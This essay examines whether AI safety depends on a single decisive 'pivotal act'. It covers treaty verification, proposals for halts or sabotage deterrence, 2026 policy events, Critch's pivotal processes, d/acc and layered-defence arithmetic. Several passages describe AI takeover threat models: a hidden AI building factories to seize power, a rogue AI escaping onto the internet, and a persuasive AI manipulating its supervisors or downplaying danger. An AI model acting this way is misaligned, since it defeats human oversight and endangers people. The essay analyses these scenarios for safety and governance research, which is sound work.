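Some doubt would remain however good the technology became. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. Each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections. Better instruments can reduce the number of inspections a cautious government needs, but they help much less if the government does not want the agreement.

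### A halt or a threat of sabotage

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) present MIRI's preferred plan, in which governments would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the monitoring, laws and institutions they would need to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They could build it before deciding whether to use it, while still disagreeing about how great the danger is. If they did call a halt, it would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher admit that this would be difficult, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

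The case that verification could be pivotal is strongest when it is part of this plan. If governments became willing to stop but couldn't check on one another, they might spend years developing a way to do so, and dangerous AI could arrive first. But the Off Switch would go unused if governments never became willing to stop.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on national self-interest instead. If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others or might escape its control, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might secretly interfere with training or, in an extreme case, bomb the data centre. The threat alone might deter countries from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading AI powers'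 position.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would be stable. Each project would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the project and disrupt it. Highly secure data centres, which would make a treaty easier to enforce, could therefore make deterrence less reliable. They rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage and low under an agreed halt.

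The difference matters because tests produce false alarms. Suppose one data centre in 100 is breaking the rules, and a test catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. Testing 100 sites would produce about six alarms on average, about five of them false. Under a treaty, inspectors could ask for more records or a temporary shutdown. But a government that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack before it knew whether the alarm was real.

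### Why a world government is a borderline case

Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline pivotal act. Such a government could stop projects in countries that would never have signed a treaty, so it might greatly reduce the danger. But a pivotal act has to make a large difference a billion years later, and monitoring protects people only while it continues.

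If a world government had a 1% chance each year of collapsing or abandoning its ban, the ban would have a 74% chance of lasting the 30 years that Yudkowsky thinks it could take to make superhuman AI safe. If the yearly chance of failure were 5%, this would fall to 21%. People would also have to use those years to work out how to make superhuman AI safe, because a ban would not do that by itself. A permanent ban would rule out good superintelligences too. A halt by treaty has many of the same weaknesses.

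### Would a clear warning be enough?

If the main obstacle is a lack of political will, evidence of danger might help more than a better power meter. Baker and colleagues note that the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis each led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation, even between rivals. They think an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or a clear enough experiment might have a similar effect. They add that countries might still refuse to cooperate unless they could verify one another's compliance.

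The same evidence can persuade one official and leave another almost unmoved. Suppose one official thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, and a colleague thinks the chance is 1%. An experiment then gives a result that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By the rules of probability, the first official's estimate should rise to about 36%, but the colleague's only to about 5%. To bring both above 50%, the result would have to be about 100 times as likely if the danger were real.

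Such strong evidence is hard to get safely, because an event that settled the argument might already be a catastrophe. An AI too weak to take over cannot demonstrate a takeover. Researchers might catch it lying or trying to escape from a test, but a sceptic could reply that the test was artificial or that developers would fix the fault before release.

Yudkowsky took the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign, but it showed only what AI could do, and nobody lost control of anything. A government could just as easily conclude that it had to move faster to avoid falling behind.

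Ten days later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He had already called for a slowdown in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is therefore poor evidence that one dramatic result can make a developer stop.

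It will also have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Other measures could provide more time. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

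Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing used to make AI more capable would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Even this modest slowdown would require some of the same technology as a treaty, because independent auditors would have to check how companies used their chips.

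### What governments did in 2026

Governments mostly chose measures that let AI development continue. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same month, the United States proposed that it and China alert each other to AI incidents, but kept export controls on chips out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In November, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

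The news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. Congress had had only two weeks to respond to the Riemann proof, which was too little time, so its progress by then mostly shows how it responded to the many earlier warnings.

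The US government came closer to calling a halt when it asked companies to pause their work on breaking internet encryption. That case had three advantages that a general warning about advanced AI lacks: the threat was specific, few companies were involved, and officials knew exactly what they wanted the companies to stop doing.

Many Americans already want slower progress. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. According to the statement, every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown.

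If the signatories are right, the lack of technology and the lack of will reinforce each other. Leaders are reluctant to propose a treaty that nobody can verify, and few people will fund verification technology until a treaty is proposed. Governments could start working on verification before they agree on a limit. A report from IFP, an American think tank, recommends using US talks with China to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

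Some people who take the danger seriously would still refuse to halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes that people can build it safely. Reliable verification would address his fear about other states but not his other two reasons. Evidence that safe development was impossible might have more effect, since Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this.

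Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause now, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei and Lifland already agree on most of the relevant facts about 2026, so another impressive AI result would not necessarily lead them to agree on what to do.

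### Could AI improve public debate?

AI might help people agree by forecasting a policy's effects, testing arguments or suggesting terms that both sides could accept. Yudkowsky dismisses this kind of plan in MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin*, using the example of GPT-4 on Twitter. He is right that good arguments do not physically restrain anyone, but the plan could still work if they changed what governments did, since governments can restrain people.

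*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that when about 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But persuading individuals about a settled question is easier than changing national policy on a disputed one, and the people who run AI companies have a financial interest in the answer.

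A persuasive AI can also mislead people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A company could use a persuasive AI to play down the danger and avoid regulation, and a misaligned AI could play down the danger for its own benefit. An AI that is very good at persuasion also understands people well enough to manipulate its supervisors, which makes it a poor candidate for passive safety.

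Forecasting seems safer, because the output can be a single number and people can compare past forecasts with what happened. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) tested a forecasting system and scored each forecast by its squared error. A 70% forecast for something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. The system averaged 0.179, compared with 0.149 for a crowd of human forecasters and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

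Models have improved since then, but a good record on elections and prices may not carry over to events without precedent. Mowshowitz reports that when Claude greatly underestimated the chance of a Riemann proof, it also called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated" for that level of effort. This one miss doesn't show that AI forecasts are generally poor, but it shows how confidently a model can misjudge progress in AI, which is what governments would most need to forecast. Forecasters also couldn't build up a record on AI takeovers, because humanity might not recover from the first one.

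AI may also be useful as a mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had an AI write statements meant to win broad support in groups that disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Those groups had much less at stake than two governments negotiating over military power. Each government would also have to trust the mediator, and Chinese and American officials have little reason to trust a model made by a company in the other country. Both governments could more easily accept the reading on a power meter that they had each inspected.

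## Does survival depend on a single result?

An international limit on AI would take inspectors, monitoring devices, laws and years of negotiation, so no single result could produce one. Some critics of pivotal acts think that no single result could ensure humanity's survival either, and that looking for one is misguided and may make the danger worse.

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

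The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch made this case in two essays in 2022. The first is about AI companies that intend to use AGI to forcibly shut down all rival projects, perhaps by hacking them, threatening them or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought a company should do this. They reasoned that one safe AGI would not stop other developers from building an unsafe one, so the first group with a safe AGI should use it to destroy the others' hardware.

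Critch shares the worry about other developers but denies that this conclusion follows, because the group does not have to act alone. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably develop abilities that surprise outsiders. It can show them to influential people who had doubted the danger, and those people can help bring in regulation.

Planning to use force could also do harm long before anyone used it. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other organisations would be reluctant to work with it, and its own staff would trust one another less as it grew. Once the company had a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before a rival could stop them. An employee with a different idea of the greater good might even steal the AI on a memory stick. Rivals who heard about the plan would fear for their property and safety and hurry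 to build AGI first.

Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet. Electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics, might do this without explosives. But he objects to AI companies planning to carry out the shutdown themselves.

### A race between two developers

A forum user sketched a game to illustrate the worry about racing. Two equally capable developers each decide once whether to race to build advanced AI or wait. Racing might cause a catastrophe, which would be equally bad for both. If the AI turns out to be safe, the developer that built it first benefits more than the other.

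In one version of the game, the first developer to build a safe AI immediately takes control of all other AI development, as it would in a successful pivotal act. The chance of catastrophe is then the same whether one developer races or both do, because only one AI matters. In the other version, nobody takes control, so if both developers race, both AIs have to be safe to avoid catastrophe.

Suppose each AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, which counts as −100. Building the first safe AI is worth 20, and a rival's safe AI is worth 10. A developer that races alone can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so a safe outcome is worth 15 on average. One developer's expected results are:

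| | Rival waits | Rival races, winner takes control | Rival races, nobody takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Developer races | −4 | −8 | −26.4 |

Both developers do best if both wait. But if the winner will take control, a developer that expects its rival to race loses less by racing too. Each might therefore race only because it fears the other will. If nobody will take control, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

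This depends on the strong assumptions that the developers agree about the risk, cannot negotiate, and do not make their AI more dangerous by hurrying. A developer that put the risk at 10% would race even if its rival waited, since it would expect 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

The same numbers also support pivotal acts. If both developers race anyway, the chance of catastrophe is 20% when the winner takes control and 36% when nobody does. With ten developers, those chances are 20% and 89%. A plan for a pivotal act could therefore raise the chance of a race but lower the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. In 2022 Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have such plans. The companies have competed hard anyway, which suggests that the absence of such plans is not enough to prevent a race.

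### Pivotal processes

In his second essay, Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of course and that no weak pivotal act exists. He sees this as a reason for no single company or AI to attempt the whole change. He calls the change a pivotal outcome, or a pivotal process when many institutions bring it about through separate actions.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various governments installed them in their own territory. Critch thinks the process would be safer because the world would change a piece at a time, and easier because nobody would have to fear a sudden attempt to take control. He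 does not predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had used burning all GPUs as his example because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

Other readers asked how the emitters would know what to shut down. An oversensitive detector would switch off ordinary computers, and an overcautious one would miss an AI that hid well. An accurate detector would need updates to recognise new kinds of AI, but a hostile AI could attack the people who wrote them. A commenter who had worked on secure hardware and software thought engineers could make the system hard to hack, but pointed out that it could still fail by not recognising a rogue AI. Dividing the work among many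 institutions would not solve this problem. It might also be unclear what an American system should do about a suspicious computer in China.

Another commenter welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want to rule out pivotal acts, because a plan with many steps and participants is slower and its flaws are harder to find. The commenter also distinguished being less likely to cause a disaster from being less likely to suffer one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators blocked some tests for the virus. This prevented harm from faulty tests, but the shortage of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a company that renounces pivotal acts may be less likely to destroy the world, yet leave the world no safer from everyone else.

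### A tidy problem that may be harder

Another criticism is that the concept of a pivotal act replaces a vague problem with a clearer but harder one. For example, "design a machine that destroys every GPU" is a clearer goal than "reduce the danger from AI", but it may be much more difficult to achieve. A critic of the term compares this with nuclear safety. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but engineers make power stations safe mainly by improving many parts and adding layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to another.

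The strict definition also leaves out gradual change. A participant in the discussion of Critch's second essay gives the example of a process that would probably persuade 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If it persuaded 20% of the remaining developers every year, only about a third would remain unpersuaded after five years, even though no single year would look pivotal. The same participant estimates about a 2% to 5% chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act will be the solution.

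Defenders of the concept reply that a specific plan looks harder than a vague one partly because its difficulties are easier to see. They compare a pivotal act to the one key that fits a particular lock, and argue that past successes with gradual change are therefore weak evidence about this case. One participant accepts that a pivotal act may be unnecessary but adds that many plans sound helpful yet never end the dangerous period, even in combination. Anyone proposing a programme of many small measures has to answer this objection.

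### Many defences at once

The best-known programme of this kind is d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration). In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority. The programme covers physical, biological and computer defences, and protection against false information. These technologies should keep people safe even if neither good people nor good AI systems are in charge.

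Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042 that people stop with several measures, none of which would have been enough alone. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. About 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket device detects the virus, and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months, although twenty years earlier it might have been five times worse than COVID-19.

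The word "differential" refers to differential technological development, an older principle that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before the dangers they protect against. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. It recommends speeding up three kinds of tool: those that help people foresee and understand problems, those that help groups negotiate and verify agreements, and those aimed at a specific danger, such as software that screens DNA orders for dangerous viruses.

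Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades, but a few months might be enough for a protective tool to arrive before the threat it addresses. Suppose an AI that can design a dangerous virus is 24 months away, and a system that can detect the virus in time is 26 months away. Speeding up the detector by three months would put it first. If the detector were four years away, the same effort would achieve much less.

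Developers could speed up a tool's development without anybody's agreement, by collecting training data for it or creating a good test of its performance. Delaying a dangerous technology is more likely to require consensus. But some of these tools could help a small group seize power, and software that makes promises binding could also make threats more credible.

AI safety researchers objected that there might not be enough time to build all the defences d/acc calls for. If AGI were three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people would also have to slow down dangerous AI. Buterin found this the most convincing criticism. He would start with legal liability for people who use AI, and perhaps also for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. But he thinks the military is the most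 likely source of a disaster, and governments usually exempt their armed forces from such rules.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. The approval would apply to every chip or to none, so no country could exempt its own. He thinks a year of emergency effort might achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

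When time is short, even a programme of many small defences depends on something close to a single decisive measure, a pause. Without it, the other defences might not be ready in time, though a pause alone would not make AI safe.

### When small measures add up

Suppose ten independent measures each cut the remaining risk by 10%. The first leaves 90% of the original risk, the second leaves 90% of that, and all ten together leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A single measure would have to cut the risk by about 65% to do as well.

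If the risk started at 30%, the ten measures together would reduce it to about 10%. The first would lower it by three percentage points and the tenth by only about one, so none would count as pivotal by Arbital's standard. Each measure has to remove a definite share of the risk, so this is not a common-pool argument. It would take 21 such measures to match Arbital's example of a pivotal card, which cuts the chance of disaster from 90% to 10%.

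The total reduction in risk depends on how much the measures overlap. Ten measures that each prevented a tenth of possible catastrophes would leave 90% of the risk if they all prevented the same tenth, and none if each prevented a different tenth.

They might also all depend on one condition, such as nobody building an unaligned superintelligence. Let *c* be the share of the original risk that comes from an AI able to defeat all the measures. Then *n* measures leave

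*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.9ⁿ

of the original risk. If *c* is 50%, ten measures leave about 67% instead of 35%, and even a hundred more could not bring this below 50%. A measure that halved the chance of anyone building such an AI would reduce the 67% to about 42%, which is more than any number of additional small defences could achieve.

Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics is about the size of *c*, which nobody can reliably measure. If *c* is close to 100%, as Yudkowsky's arguments imply, small measures are nearly useless. If *c* is 10%, ten such measures leave only about 41% of the risk.

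The calculation also treats the defences as layers that an AI has to get through one after another. If the AI can instead choose among ten separate routes, it needs only one to be open. If defenders have an independent 90% chance of closing each route, the chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Could good AI systems hold off a bad one?

Supporters of layered defence often expect well-behaved AI systems to do much of the defending. Byrnes argues that people might not trust these systems enough to let them. For example, a well-behaved AI might discover that an attacker could shut down thousands of hospitals, and propose replacing their software that night. The hospitals would sensibly want months of testing first, since they could not be sure that the AI was trustworthy, while a hostile AI could act without anyone's permission.

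*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a danger that would remain even if every AI obeyed its owner. As more people came to control self-improving AI systems, somebody might order one to hide, become more powerful and take over. It could build self-copying factories out of sight, underground if necessary, until it had developed an effective weapon. If 1,000 people controlled such systems, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of giving this order, the chance that somebody would give it within a year would be about 63%. Better computer security would not stop such an AI, because it would not need to attack any computers until it was ready to take over.

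Christiano responds to stories like this by arguing that a hostile AI would face a different world from today's. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that before any AI could decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other systems would either have killed people by more ordinary means or have radically advanced human research. Another participant in the debate with Yudkowsky wants aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage armed forces about as well as unaligned AI could, so that a large coalition using it could expect to hold its own against a smaller one that used unaligned AI freely.

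Defenders might also get some practice before they face the most dangerous AI. An early misaligned AI might act while it is still weak, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that it might seek something less than control of the world. Ordinary defences would have a better chance against such an AI, and its actions would warn people that more dangerous attempts might follow.

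This answer is reasonable if many groups have comparable AI systems and most of the systems are aligned, but much weaker if one developer leaps ahead of the rest. It also does not solve the problem of trust that worries Byrnes, because the coalition would have to put AI in charge of factories and weapons. If all the systems had the same hidden fault, the AI systems used for defense would become the threat.

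Layered defence could also give people more time to use AI safely. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but too weak to overcome people's countermeasures. This is a version of the middle range between what people can do alone and the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Better defences raise the upper limit, so a measure that is far from pivotal might make it safe to use an AI capable of a more important result. But Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely if the safety problems are hard, AI labour speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research, and nobody does much to restrain development.

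### Which routes to survival need a decisive result?

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if it does, it will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, which could happen in four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
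- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

A technical plateau would not require a decisive result or much effort from anyone. But Cappelen and his colleagues consider the next few thousand years, a long time for a scientific barrier to last, and AI's progress in 2026 shows little sign of such a barrier.

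A ban would require the whole world to agree, even though every country would have an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. Cappelen and his colleagues suggest using AI accidents to build support for one. A better monitoring device could help, but governments would still have to negotiate the ban and keep enforcing it. That makes a ban closer to a pivotal process than to a single result.

The case for needing a decisive result is strongest for alignment, because survival could depend on finding a method that works. But that method might come from many small improvements, and developers would still have to use it. Cappelen and his colleagues expect conflict with AI because resources are limited and people plan to control AI. They suggest cooperating with AI systems and creating conditions in which they are content to coexist with people. That would depend on laws and institutions as well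 as discoveries.

Oversight must be extremely reliable for as long as dangerous AI can exist. If overseers had a 99% chance of stopping each dangerous AI, and 200 appeared over the centuries, they would have only about a 13% chance of stopping them all. A new way of detecting bad goals could help greatly, but people would have to keep improving it as AI became more capable.

Cappelen and his colleagues compare the four routes to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but disaster gets through only if the holes line up. If each route has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

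They argue that each route faces its own difficulties, but a race between AI companies could damage three of them at once by making a ban harder to agree on and leaving less time for alignment and oversight. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all four routes failed would rise from 6% to 25%, even if each still had a 50% chance of working. A result that ended the race, perhaps by letting governments verify a slowdown, could therefore matter a great deal even if it did not guarantee that any one route would work.
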